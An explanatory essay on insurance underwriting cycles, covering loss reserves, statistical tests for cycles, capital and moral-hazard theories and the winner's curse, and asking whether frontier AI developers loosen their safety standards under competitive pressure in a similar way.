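# What insurance underwriting cycles reveal about AI safety standards under competitive pressure

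## What is an underwriting cycle, and why compare AI developers with insurers?

Underwriting is the central decision in insurance: which risks to insure, at what price and on what terms. The underwriting cycle is the alternation of soft and hard insurance markets. In a soft market, insurers compete intensely for business, so insurance is cheap, easy to buy and comes on generous terms. In a hard market, prices rise sharply, terms tighten and some buyers struggle to find cover at all. When insurers sell policies too cheaply in a soft market, they receive the premiums at once, but the claims that show the price was too low can arrive years later.

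Something similar may happen among the companies that build the most capable AI models. They compete intensely, and each decides largely for itself how much testing and protection a model needs before release. A developer that releases early gains customers immediately, while any harm from a poorly tested model comes later. How closely the two industries compare depends on details, starting with how an insurer knows whether it is making money.

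### How an insurer works out its profit

An insurer collects the price of a policy, the premium, before it knows what the policy will cost, whereas a furniture maker knows roughly what a table costs before selling it. Warren Buffett, then chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate with large insurance businesses, told shareholders in its annual letter (Berkshire Hathaway, 2025) that it can take thirty years or more to learn the cost. Berkshire was still paying substantial sums on asbestos exposures from at least fifty years earlier.

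No insurer can keep a year's books open that long, so it estimates. It forecasts what the year's claims will cost in the end and sets aside a loss reserve for the part it has not yet paid. Buffett, in *Warren Buffett’s 1984 Shareholder Letter*, listed what goes into the loss figure in a single year's accounts:

- claims that arose during the year and that the insurer has already paid
- estimates for claims that customers have reported but the insurer has not settled
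- estimates for claims that have arisen but that nobody has reported yet
- corrections to the estimates of earlier years

Only the payments are certain. The company's own employees judge everything else, and its profit depends on their judgments.

The usual measure of how a year went is the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, has the exact form:

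loss ratio = (claims paid + reserves for unpaid claims) ÷ premiums earned

An insurer's combined ratio is its claims plus its expenses, as a share of premiums. Premiums are "earned" as the period of cover runs out, so half of a one-year premium counts after six months. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu (2013), in *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, define the underwriting profit margin as one minus the combined ratio, before investment income. A combined ratio of 95% means an underwriting profit of five cents on each dollar of premium, and one of 110% means a loss of ten cents.

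A loss ratio includes reserves, so it can change long after the year has ended. This later change in the first estimate is called loss development. Some development is unavoidable, and it can go in either direction, but Weiss Ratings' *Glossary*, from a firm that rates insurers' finances, warns that an insurer that underestimates claims year after year is inflating both its income and its capital.

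How long a wrong estimate can go uncorrected depends on the kind of insurance. Insurers generally pay for damage to a car within a year of the accident. For medical malpractice, the delay is typically five years or more, according to Weiss Ratings. Insurance with such long delays is called long-tailed. Most liability insurance is long-tailed because injuries can take years to appear and lawsuits take years to finish.

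### One liability policy, from sale to settlement

In an invented example of the delay, an insurer sells a one-year liability policy to a small ladder manufacturer. The policy covers injuries that happen during the year, even if the injured person sues later. Commission and administration cost $30,000. The insurer's records show that claims on similar policies average $100,000, so an adequate premium would be about $130,000. But a rival has quoted $105,000. The underwriter decides that this manufacturer is safer than most, estimates claims at $60,000, and wins the business with a premium of $100,000.

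| End of year | Events so far | Paid | Reserve | Estimated total claims | Loss ratio | Profit or loss on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No claims reported | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 60% | +$10,000 |
| 3 | A roofer sues over a fall in year 1 | $5,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 | 60% | +$10,000 |
| 5 | The roofer's injury proves permanent; a second person sues | $20,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 | 90% | −$20,000 |
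| 8 | The insurer settles both cases | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | 120% | −$50,000 |

The policy looks profitable in the accounts for four years. The first lawsuit does not change this, because the claims staff think the existing reserve will cover it. The insurer later corrects the accounts by recording a $30,000 charge in year 5 and another in year 8, leaving the profit reported for year 1 unchanged.

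Meanwhile, the insurer has been making new decisions based on that profit. If it renewed the policy every year at the same price and with equally optimistic assumptions, by the end of year 4 it would have reported a $40,000 profit on four policies, although its own records should have led it to expect a $120,000 loss. A manager who looked only at the reported results would have seen a reason to sell more.

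The final loss of $50,000 overstates the underwriter's error, though. Underpricing means charging less than expected claims and costs, given what could be known at the time of sale. By that test the policy was $30,000 too cheap, and the other $20,000 was bad luck. Had nobody fallen off a ladder, the same underpriced policy would have earned $70,000. So a loss does not prove that a price was too low, and a profit does not prove that it was high enough. (Investment income softens the result but does not rescue it here. At 3% a year, the $70,000 left after expenses would earn less than $20,000 over the eight years.)

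Something similar happened in Berkshire's own accounts. In his 1984 letter, Buffett compared the underwriting results first reported to shareholders with the same results as they looked a year later. A profit of about $1.5 million for 1981 had become a loss of $1.1 million, and the loss for 1983 had grown from $33.2 million to $51.0 million. The first figures for 1981, 1982 and 1983 all made the company look better than the later ones did, but the 1980 profit had been understated, rising from $6.7 million to $14.9 million. Buffett attributed part of the trouble to the company having badly underestimated how much more willing juries and courts were becoming to make rich defendants pay. He also thought that he and his managers would have acted more urgently had they known the size of the losses.

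That admission matters more for the cycle than the accounting does, because an insurer that does not know it is losing money has no reason to stop.

### From one policy to a whole market

*Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* (Holzheu and Finucane, 2021) describes how the phases are supposed to follow one another. Holzheu and Finucane are economists at the research institute of Swiss Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). Insurers cut prices to gain market share, and profits fall until some of them offer less cover. With less competition, prices rise, underwriting standards become stricter and profits recover. The profits attract new capital, the investors' money that backs the policies, and competition picks up again.

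The soft phase lasts longer because insurers learn late what their losses are. *An insurance soft market landing*, in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine *Actuarial Review*, points out that insurers tend to underestimate losses in a soft market, which encourages them to keep cutting prices. In a hard market they tend to overestimate losses, so business looks worse than it is and prices stay high. Page *GIM1240* of the UK tax authority's insurance manual describes a second cycle, in the size of insurers' estimating errors, which runs closely in step with the cycle in prices. The causes of this second cycle are disputed. Ordinary statistical methods may work badly when prices keep moving. Another possibility, which Harrington, Niehaus and Yu consider, is that firms charging low prices deliberately understate their first loss estimates to hide those prices from regulators. The ladder policy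 is consistent with either explanation, since its low price and low loss estimate came from the same optimistic guess.

Insurance for company directors and officers, which pays when shareholders or others sue a firm's managers, is a recent example. Actuarial Review describes a soft phase from 2016 to 2019 and a hard one from 2020 to 2022, when prices rose sharply and underwriting became stricter. In 2024 the line had a loss ratio of 49%, its best in more than a decade. But a disproportionate number of claims from 2016 to 2019 were still open, and some could cost more than insurers had reserved. Insurers therefore still did not know for certain how badly they had priced policies they sold five to eight years earlier.

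### What a frontier AI developer decides

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the large ones have published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

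A framework centers on conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical one: if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor its use in real time. The condition in such a promise is a capability threshold. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

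The "then" half varies considerably. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model at its highest risk level until the safeguards are good enough, and Meta promises to stop development altogether at its own highest level. NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that passes a critical threshold until suitable safeguards are in place, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon does not commit to pausing development, and that it is unclear whether "deploy" includes use inside the company. Developers also change these documents, sometimes substantially, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

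A framework is only the written part of what matters. A developer's safety standard is the testing, safeguards and conditions that it actually requires before it trains or releases a model, and it comes down to a handful of choices:

- **Time for testing.** How many weeks do testers get with the finished model, and can they ask for more?
- **Capability thresholds.** How dangerous must a model be before the stricter rules apply, and how strong must the evidence be?
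- **Safeguards.** What protection must be working before release? Anthropic's current set for chemical and biological weapons includes automatic filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, limits on access, and security against theft.
- **Conditions for delay.** What result would make the company postpone a release or stop training, and who has the authority to do it?

An AI developer can loosen its safety standards without changing its written framework. It can give testers ten days instead of thirty, or accept weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold. Insurers can similarly keep the price the same but drop an exclusion, or take on a customer they would have refused a year earlier. So in both industries, the published terms don't fully show what firms accept.

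The rest of the evidence on AI is also thin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply with their own frameworks, no standard external audit exists, and the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk. AI developers have no measure like an insurer's loss ratio, which may be wrong for years until claims correct it.

### The question, and three claims inside it

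Insurers and AI developers can both win business now by accepting risks whose consequences appear later. Insurers have often done so when competition was strong. Do AI developers loosen their safety standards under the same pressure?

People who answer yes by citing the underwriting cycle may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The most basic claim is that competition loosens standards, meaning that firms accept more risk than they otherwise would because rivals are close behind. A less strict standard isn't enough to show this. An insurer that cuts its price because accidents have become rarer is not underpricing, and a developer may drop a test because it has learned that the test was useless. The evidence therefore has to distinguish competitive pressure from better knowledge.

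A further claim is that standards recover after they loosen. In insurance, this can happen because losses drive some firms to withdraw, and those that remain can be choosier. But loosening alone doesn't guarantee a recovery, and standards could stay low or fall again with each new rival. A regulator who expects the market to correct itself can wait if the damage in the meantime is tolerable, but waiting only prolongs the exposure if no correction is coming.

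The strongest claim is that the pattern is regular enough to forecast the next turn. Insurance specialists disagree about this. *GIM1240* gives a period of about eight years for the less volatile kinds of insurance and likens their results to a regular wave, while Holzheu and Finucane find that cycles have become longer and less regular. The claim cannot yet be established for AI developers, because the first safety framework is just over three years old, less than half the length of one eight-year cycle. But a single fall in standards could do harm even if it were not part of a regular cycle.

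## Do insurance prices really move in cycles?

In a 2007 survey, underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market named managing the cycle as their industry's most important challenge, for the third year running. Boyer and Owadally (2015) cite the survey in *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids*, but argue that there may be no regular cycle to manage. ("Apophenia" means seeing patterns in random data, and "cryptids" are mythical creatures.) Economists agree that insurance prices rise and fall, but disagree about whether the swings are regular enough to predict. Much of the disagreement concerns a single statistical test.

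### The standard test

The test is a second-order autoregression, an equation that predicts a year's underwriting result from the results of the two years before it:

result this year = constant + a × (result last year) + b × (result two years ago) + random shock

The result can be a loss ratio, a combined ratio or another measure of profitability. Researchers estimate the coefficients a and b from past data. In insurance, a usually turns out to be positive, so good years tend to follow good years. If b is negative enough, the result from two years ago pulls the other way, and the series overshoots its average and swings back. The equation implies a cycle when

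a² + 4b < 0

and the length of the cycle in years is then

2π ÷ arccos(a ÷ (2√−b))

with the arccosine in radians.

In 1987 the economists Cummins and Outreville applied this test to thirteen countries, using annual figures from 1957 to 1979. *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?* (Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden, 2012) gives the US coefficients from that study as 0.90 for a and −0.77 for b. These meet the condition for a cycle, because a² + 4b is 0.81 − 3.08 = −2.27, which is below zero. Dividing 0.90 by 2√0.77 gives 0.513, which is the cosine of 1.032 radians. Dividing 2π by that angle gives a cycle of about 6.1 years.

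Suppose one year's result is 10 points better than average, the year before was exactly average, and no more shocks arrive. Under the equation, the next year's result is 9.0 points above average, and the one after that is 0.4 above. The third and fourth years are 6.6 and 6.2 points below average, the fifth is 0.5 below, and the sixth is 4.3 above. Each cycle is less than half the size of the last, so the pattern fades without new shocks. Even so, an insurer that trusted the equation could expect a bad year three years after a very good one.

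### Why a cycle is so easy to find

The US estimate comes from only 23 years of data, which contain fewer than four six-year cycles. Within that sample, the estimate looks solid. Each coefficient has a standard error (a typical estimation error) of about 0.13, so the pair lies roughly four standard errors inside the cyclical range. But later data give very different results. Boyer and Owadally ran the same kind of regression on US figures for 1969 to 2004, once allowing for a steady long-term trend and once without.

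| US data | a | b | Implied cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1979 (Cummins and Outreville) | 0.904 | −0.767 | 6.1 years |
| 1969–2004, with a trend | 0.870 | −0.304 | about 9.5 years |
| 1969–2004, without a trend | 0.905 | −0.215 | 28.4 years |

In the last row a² + 4b is only −0.04, so a tiny change in either coefficient would make the cycle disappear. The choice about the trend matters because the industry's results also shift slowly. *A Reexamination of Excess Returns and the Underwriting Cycle* (Browne, Hoyt and Marais, 2022) found that shareholder-owned US insurers, taken together, made no underwriting profit in any quarter for a long stretch of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. Profits have been more common since then. The data do not settle how much of such a change is trend and how much is cycle, so a researcher has to decide.

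Boyer and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that even coefficients chosen at random will usually show a cycle. If an industry's results settle down after a shock, a and b must lie inside a triangle with corners at (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (0, 1). The triangle has an area of 4, and the part where a² + 4b is negative has an area of 8/3. So someone who picked the coefficients at random from the triangle, using no insurance data, would find a cycle two-thirds of the time. With a third past year in the equation, the share rises to 93%.

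Published studies have done no better than that. Boyer and colleagues found cycles in 80 of 134 series, or 60%. Boyer and Owadally later pooled 194 series from various countries and kinds of insurance and found cycles in 66%, with an average length of 7.6 years. When they drew coefficients at random, keeping the coefficient a positive and ignoring cycles longer than thirty years, the average cycle length was 7.5 years. Boyer and colleagues concluded that underwriting cycles "exist only because we expect them to exist".

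That goes too far, because two-thirds of the equations in the triangle do describe cyclical series, so two-thirds is not the test's rate of false alarms. The match with the published studies shows that counting cycles is poor evidence, but it does not show that the insurance data are random. Boyer and Owadally also acknowledge that the benchmark depends on what one treats as given. The published estimates of a are positive, and a random draw from the whole triangle produces both a positive a and a cycle only one-third of the time. 66% looks impressive against that figure. They answer that nobody doubts that good years follow good years, so a positive a should not count as evidence of a cycle.

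Their check of individual series is more informative: of the 98 with available standard errors, 69 appeared to have a cycle, but only 21 passed a test of both coefficients together, and only 11 passed a stricter test. If none of the 98 had a cycle, a test with a 5% error rate would still pass about five, so some of the cycles are probably real. But many of the series cover the same countries and years, so the number of independent passes is smaller than these counts suggest.

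### Can anyone forecast the next turn?

A cycle is of little use to an insurer unless it helps with prediction, so Boyer and colleagues tried eight ways of separating a cycle from its trend in US results for 1967 to 2004. For each year from 1981, they re-estimated everything using only the data available by then and forecast how the result would change. They compared these forecasts with those of a simple benchmark that used past results directly.

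In forecasts one year ahead, the benchmark had a typical error of 4.42 points, compared with 4.32 for the best cycle model and 5.37 for the worst. Two years ahead, the benchmark's error was 5.82, compared with 5.69 for the best cycle model and 7.50 for the worst. Chance could explain each improvement over the benchmark.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the benchmark is itself a regression on past results, so it can pick up part of a cyclical pattern. Its success shows that estimating a separate cycle added nothing, not that the future was unpredictable. Second, the forecasting tests rarely detect a weak cycle. In the paper's appendix, Boyer and colleagues simulated 5,000 artificial histories with a cycle about as strong as the one they had estimated from the real data. The tests detected it only 4% to 11% of the time, hardly more often than a false alarm would occur. With much more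 persistent cycles, the best method succeeded in 90% of trials. The forecasting results therefore count against a strong, steady cycle but provide little evidence about a weak one. Boyer and Owadally are more careful, concluding that the series are too short to establish either the presence or the absence of cycles of this kind.

### Studies that still find cycles

Other researchers have replaced the autoregression with a frequency-domain test, which fits waves of many lengths to the data to see whether any single wave accounts for an unusually large share of the movement. In *New evidence for underwriting cycles in US property-liability insurance*, Lazar and Denuit (2012) used both kinds of test on the inflation-adjusted growth of US premiums. Every method found a cycle, but the estimates of its length differed.

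Hofmann and Sattarhoff (2023), in *Underwriting Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance*, found a US cycle of eight to nine years. Hofmann's slides on the study, *Modeling Underwriting Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance*, show that it used annual loss ratios from 1967 to 2018 and put the probability of so strong a wave arising by chance at 0.00008. That calculation assumes that, without a cycle, each year's result would be independent of the last. Insurance results come in runs, so the probability could be low even if there were no cycle. Runs alone would usually make the longest waves the strongest, so a peak at eight to nine years is some evidence of a real cycle, though it is based on only about six repetitions in one country.

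Using almost thirty years of quarterly data, the same study also improved on ordinary forecasts with models that marked the dates of catastrophes. An insurer making a forecast cannot mark the next hurricane this way because it does not know when it will happen.

The most favorable recent result comes from Brazil. Hanbali (2025), in *Insurance cycles detection using neural networks*, first generated thousands of artificial series, half with cycles and half without, to test how well each method told them apart. The autoregressive method classified about 88% of them correctly, much better than Boyer and colleagues' criticism would suggest. When a series contained an extreme value or a sudden lasting shift, the method mostly erred by missing real cycles. Neural networks, which learn to recognize patterns from examples, did better still.

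Hanbali then applied the methods to Brazilian car insurance, where half-yearly prices from 2006 to 2020 are public for 410 groups of drivers, divided by region, sex and age. The autoregression detected cycles in about 80% of the groups, and the best network detected them in 405 of the 410. These are actual prices, whereas most earlier studies had to work from insurers' accounts. But all the groups belong to one national market and their prices partly move together, so the 405 results are closer to one example than to 405 independent ones. The price is the premium per unit of insured value, so a wave of car thefts could also produce a price cycle. And fourteen years contain only about three cycles, too few to show that the next would follow at the same interval.

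### Swings without a timetable

Prices could also alternate between high and low without keeping to a schedule. *The Dynamics of Insurance Prices* (Henriet, Klimenko and Rochet, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a competitive market in which this happens. In the model, the industry's capital rises and falls between an upper limit, where insurers pay dividends, and a lower one, where they raise new money. Prices change direction at these limits, and the resulting reversals are uneven and only weakly predictable. The model shows only that such a market is possible, but that is enough to show that cheap and expensive periods can alternate without a regular cycle.

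In *Loss Ratio Dynamics*, Grace (2021) fitted a model to quarterly US data from 2001 to 2020 in which the market switches between states, each with its own average loss ratio. In the two-state version, the state with a loss ratio of about 59% lasted nine quarters on average, and the state with a ratio of about 70% lasted less than three. Grace found no regular cycle. Insurers differed widely, and only one group, made up of 64 firms with about 6% of premiums, switched at roughly the pace reported in older studies.

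The 70% state is probably not what insurers mean by a soft market, though. A soft market normally lasts years, whereas some of the high-loss quarters are probably quarters with disasters. The average loss ratio jumped, for example, in the quarter of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Grace's evidence is therefore more useful for questioning whether there is a regular cycle than for dating the soft and hard periods.

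Browne and colleagues, who studied US results from 1970 to 2021, keep the word "cycle" but put it in quotation marks. They use it to mean that periods when insurers rebuild their capacity alternate with periods when competition pushes premiums down, and they accept that this pattern may be neither periodic nor predictable. When underwriters talk about managing the cycle, they mostly mean it in this looser sense.

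### How much of the movement do costs explain?

Premiums can rise sharply even if insurance was not underpriced before. Economists judge prices against the perfect-markets model, in which insurers compete fully and can raise capital easily. In this model, the premium equals the expected claims, discounted for the interest the insurer will earn before paying them, plus expenses, taxes and the cost of holding capital. Price changes that only match changes in these costs are not evidence of underpricing.

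Interest rates strongly affect premiums in long-tailed insurance. To pay a $100,000 claim in five years, an insurer needs about $68,000 today if it can earn 8% a year, but about $86,000 if it can earn only 3%. A fall in interest rates from 8% to 3% would justify a 27% increase in the claims part of the premium, even with no change in risk.

Harrington, Danzon and Epstein (2008), in *"Crises" in medical malpractice insurance*, applied the model to US malpractice premiums from 1981 to 2003. Growth in insurers' first estimates of claims explained 64% of the variation in premium growth, and adding the effect of interest rates raised the share to 76%. *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* also attributes a material part of premium growth in the 1980s to higher and more uncertain forecasts of liability claims. Much of what customers experienced as a cycle was a rise in the cost of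 providing insurance.

The 76% measures how closely premiums followed the insurers' own cost estimates, not how much of the movement was justified. Those estimates can be wrong in the same direction as the price, as they were in the ladder manufacturer's policy. Malpractice insurers' first estimates for 1980 to 1984 proved much too low, and those for 1986 to the mid-1990s proved too high. Random mistakes in the estimates, on the other hand, would make costs look less important than they were. Harrington and colleagues found only modest signs of a cycle in the variation that costs left unexplained, and their 23 years of data included just two soft markets and two hard ones.

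Using later and better estimates of claims, and allowing for interest, Harrington and colleagues put the industry's profit margin on malpractice insurance at −22% in 1983, +43% in 1988 and −30% in 1999. Premiums hardly rose for most of the 1990s. In 2001 and 2002 some states saw increases of up to 60%, and in 2003 the typical increase for three common medical specialties was 17% to 18% after inflation. These were real soft and hard markets, but the two low points were sixteen years apart. A six-year cycle would have put the next low after 1983 around 1989, just after margins peaked.

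So if AI developers loosened their safety standards this year, the insurance evidence would give no reason to expect a recovery in six or nine years. Predicting a recovery would require knowing what makes firms lower their standards.

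## Why do insurers charge too little when competition is strong?

An underwriter who sells a policy too cheaply may not know it. But insurers also have reasons to cut a price they know is already too low. Economists and people in the industry have proposed several explanations, which differ on which firms start the price cutting and why others follow.

### Capital that is slow to come and slow to leave

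An insurer needs capital because claims can exceed its forecasts. Bad luck with individual customers largely averages out over thousands of policies, but a hurricane or a new court ruling affects many policies at once. Capital therefore limits how much insurance a careful company can sell. Suppose insurers hold $1 of capital for every $2 of premiums. With $100 million of capital, they can sell policies with $200 million in premiums. If a disaster destroys $30 million of the capital, they can sell only $140 million, and customers who still want as much insurance as before bid up the price.

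*Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) describes how the economists Winter and Gron built a theory of the underwriting cycle on this limit. The theory depends on capital being expensive to replace. A manufacturer needs time to build a factory, but an insurer can use new money to back policies immediately, so a shortage should end quickly unless raising money is costly.

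Raising money by selling new shares is often costly. Gron and Lucas (1998), in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, cite evidence that an industrial company's share price falls by 2% to 3% on average when it announces a sale of new shares. One likely reason is that investors suspect managers of selling shares when the shares are overpriced. For a typical company, the loss in value equals about 20% of the money it raises.

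Cummins and Danzon point out a further difficulty for insurers with large old claims. Suppose an insurer owes $100 million on old policies and has only $80 million. If investors put in $20 million, all of it goes toward the old claims. The old policyholders are safer but pay nothing extra, and the company is still worth nothing to its shareholders.

These costs also keep capital in the industry after good years. An insurer that pays out its profits may have to raise that money again after the next disaster, so it keeps more than it currently needs and uses the surplus to back additional policies. When many insurers do this, the supply of insurance grows and margins shrink. The theory therefore predicts that premiums will be low relative to expected claims when capital is plentiful, and high when it is scarce.

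This explains hard markets better than soft ones. Capital returned fairly soon after heavy losses. The insurers that Gron and Lucas studied sold new shares only four times in 1984, raising $223 million, but 58 times in 1985 and 1986, raising almost $5.9 billion.

Spare capital can lead an insurer to accept a thin margin but not a loss, because leaving the capital idle is better than charging a price that doesn't cover costs. Even in the model by Henriet and colleagues, where capital drives prices, insurers always expect a profit. Prices below cost must therefore have another cause.

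### Owners who do not bear the whole loss

Cummins and Danzon report that failures of US property and liability insurers rose from about 10 a year in 1969–1983 to 32 a year in 1984–1990. This conflicts with Winter and Gron's assumption that insurers almost never fail. In *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, Harrington and Danzon (1994) report that people in the industry blamed the largest failures of the mid-1980s on underpriced liability insurance.

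Harrington and Danzon explain how charging too little could benefit an insurer's owners through moral hazard, the incentive to take excessive risk because others bear much of the loss if the insurer fails. Suppose a court ruling that affects every policy will make claims either 60 or 140 per policy, with equal probability, so expected claims are 100. An insurer with no capital charges 90 per policy (ignoring its expenses). If claims are 60, the owners keep 30. If claims are 140, the insurer pays out the 90 and fails, but the owners lose nothing because limited liability protects their other property. On average, the owners gain 15 per policy, although the price is 10 below expected claims.

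The missing money comes from the people with claims, who half the time are paid 50 less than they are owed, unless someone else covers the difference. In this extreme case, the owners would profit on average from any price above 60. An insurer with capital of 50 per policy would have to pay the claims in full, so at a price of 90 it would either gain 30 or lose 50, an average loss of 10.

A careful customer would refuse to buy from the insurer with no capital, but guaranty funds weaken this caution. These funds, which US states introduced mostly in the early to mid-1970s, charge other insurers to pay a failed insurer's claims up to a limit. A customer with this protection can choose the cheapest quote and worry less about whether the company will survive. The charges do not depend on how much risk an insurer takes, so a reckless company pays no extra for the protection that helps it attract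 customers. Payments to the funds rose from an average of $37 million a year in 1969–1983 to $492 million in 1984–1990.

Customers would have trouble judging an insurer's finances even without the funds. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, a legal reference site, describes monitoring insurers as a collective action problem. All customers benefit if someone checks the company, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Some customers do care about an insurer's finances, however. Cummins and Danzon found that financially safer insurers charged higher prices in the 1980s, which would be difficult if buyers looked only at price.

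Many insurers also have a strong reason to avoid failure. Their owners would lose the company's franchise value, which consists largely of quasi-rents: future profits from existing customers or reputation. In simplified form, the model by Harrington and Danzon is

value to owners = expected margin on policies − operating costs − (probability of failure × franchise value)

The expected margin here counts only the owners' own gains and losses, including the cost of the capital they put in. If failure also cost the owners in the example 40 per policy in future profits, their average gain of 15 would become an average loss of 5. The model implies that insurers with more franchise value, meaning future profits they would lose by failing, charge higher prices and hold more capital.

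Underpricing should therefore start with companies that have little to lose. These include new companies without loyal customers. A previously sound insurer can also end up with little to lose after heavy losses, and underprice as a gamble on recovering. Harrington and Danzon also expect such insurers to grow quickly and to understate claims in their first estimates.

### The most optimistic bid wins

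Insurers can also underprice when all of them are honest and unbiased. Suppose five insurers forecast the claims on the same policy, and their forecasts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The true expected cost is 100, so the forecasts are right on average. Each insurer quotes its own forecast, again ignoring expenses and profit, and the customer chooses the lowest quote. The insurer that forecast 80 wins the business over the one that forecast correctly, and can expect to lose 20.

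Insurers competing for business face the winner's curse, in which the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win the business and lose money on it. An insurer wins policies when its rivals expect higher claims, so an estimate of claims that was reasonable before the bidding is too low for the policies it wins.

An insurer can protect itself by adding a margin to its forecast. If all five insurers added 20, the winner would charge 100 and break even. But the margin must be larger when there are more bidders. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The lowest of two forecasts will then average about 93, the lowest of five about 87, and the lowest of nine 84. To break even, insurers need to add about 7 when there are two bidders and 16 when there are nine. Stronger competition therefore tempts insurers to cut the margin when they need a larger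 one.

Harrington and Danzon think established insurers have probably learned to make this correction, while newcomers may not have. Suppose the insurer with the forecast of 90 is a newcomer that adds nothing, and the other four add 20. Their quotes are 100, 120, 130 and 140, so the newcomer wins at 90 and can expect to lose 10, even though another insurer had a lower forecast. In long-tailed insurance, it could repeat the mistake for years before finding out from the claims.

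The winner's curse and insurer moral hazard both appear in the accounts as low prices, rapid growth and claims estimates that later prove too low. To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether the low-priced insurers were inexperienced or had little to lose.

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies*, the actuary Feldblum maintains that insurers kept cutting prices in the early 1980s even though they knew the cost of general liability claims was rising rapidly. Feldblum thinks they were responding to their competitors.

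### Why a sound insurer matches a bad price

Suppose an insurer with experienced staff and plenty of capital has a customer whose policy is due for renewal. The policy costs the insurer 110 in total. Of this, 98 is the marginal cost, the expected claims and expenses the insurer would avoid if the customer left. The other 12 is the policy's share of costs the insurer must cover either way, such as offices, computer systems and the money already spent to attract customers. A rival offers the customer the same policy for 100.

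| | Keep the price at 110 and lose the customer | Match the offer of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 0 | 100 |
| Costs that depend on this policy | 0 | 98 |
| Costs the insurer must cover anyway | 12 | 12 |
| Result for the year | −12 | −10 |

The insurer loses 10 if it matches the rival's price and 12 if it refuses. If it matches, the customer may stay after the price returns to 110, and each year at that price would contribute 12 toward costs the insurer must cover anyway. These future contributions are the quasi-rents it wants to protect. They normally discourage a company from taking risks that could bankrupt it, but they also give it a reason to match a rival's price cuts.

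The rival may have chosen 100 because its owners were gambling or because its forecast was too optimistic. Once other insurers match the price, the shortfall is the same either way. If ten insurers have the same costs and 1,000 such customers each, at a price of 100 they fall a total of 100,000 short of their full costs, even though only one of them made the first cut. No insurer can fix this alone, because if it went back to 110, it would lose its customers to the other nine.

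Feldblum shows how keeping prices high becomes harder as more insurers cut theirs. Suppose insurers with 10% of the market cut prices and increase their business by a tenth in a year. The others fall from 90% of the market to 89%, a small loss compared with the profit from keeping their prices high. If insurers with half the market do the same, the others fall from 50% to 45%, losing a tenth of their business.

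Small insurers have the most reason to start cutting prices. In a simplified version of Feldblum's argument, an insurer that undercuts everyone captures the whole market for one year, and then competition eliminates all profit. At a discount rate of 10%, an insurer with half the market would give up expected profits worth 5.5 times the industry's annual profit, so it would lose by undercutting. An insurer with 2% of the market would give up only 0.22 times the annual profit, so it would gain. Real customers switch much more slowly, but small insurers also benefit because their larger rivals rarely monitor their prices.

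New companies lose even less by cutting prices, since they have no existing customers who would also pay the lower price. *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies* describes insurance as easy to enter but difficult to enter successfully, because newcomers tend to attract the customers other companies do not want. *Competition-Originated Cycles and Insurance Strategies* (2010) models a newcomer that slashes premiums near the top of the cycle, when prices are high. In the model, the established companies respond together, and the market price can fall far enough to ruin some of them.

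It is less clear how far sound insurers will follow their rivals' price cuts. In the simplest version of Harrington and Danzon's argument, sound insurers stop at marginal cost, which is 98 in the example. But an insurer that expected prices to recover could rationally go lower. It could charge 95, lose 3 on the policy this year, and more than recover the loss if the customer paid 110 the next year. Feldblum believes that general liability prices did fall below marginal cost in 1982, and perhaps in 1981. On this account, established insurers temporarily accepted losses to persuade aggressive rivals that growth would not be profitable. But outsiders cannot observe an insurer's marginal cost or motives, and Feldblum acknowledges having no data on the causes of the cycle.

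### Sales targets, pay and fear

So far this section has treated the insurer as a single decision maker, but in practice an employee sets the price. *The Insurance Industry as a Complex Social System* (Owadally, Zhou and Wright, 2018) reviews several explanations based on the behavior of employees. One is the 2004 argument by Fitzpatrick, an insurance lawyer, that fear drives the cycle. Insurers reward underwriters for the amount of business they bring in, so an underwriter who refuses underpriced business risks losing a promotion or a job to someone who accepts it. An underwriter who accepts it may have moved to another company before the claims arrive. National Indemnity, a Berkshire Hathaway company, tries to remove the fear of losing a job by promising not to lay off staff when sales fall.

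Influence within the company can also shift with profits. In profitable years, underwriters have more say and push for growth. After losses, claims staff and actuaries, who calculate prices from claims statistics, gain influence. As profits return, memories of the losses fade and the underwriters regain their influence.

The best direct evidence of such pressure comes from Buckle and Carolin, the founders of the insurance consultancy UWX. They surveyed 120 engineering and construction underwriters in 31 countries about the soft market of 2013 to 2017. The underwriters rated the policy terms on offer 3.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very deficient) to 10 (very sufficient). They strongly rejected the idea that their poor results were just bad luck.

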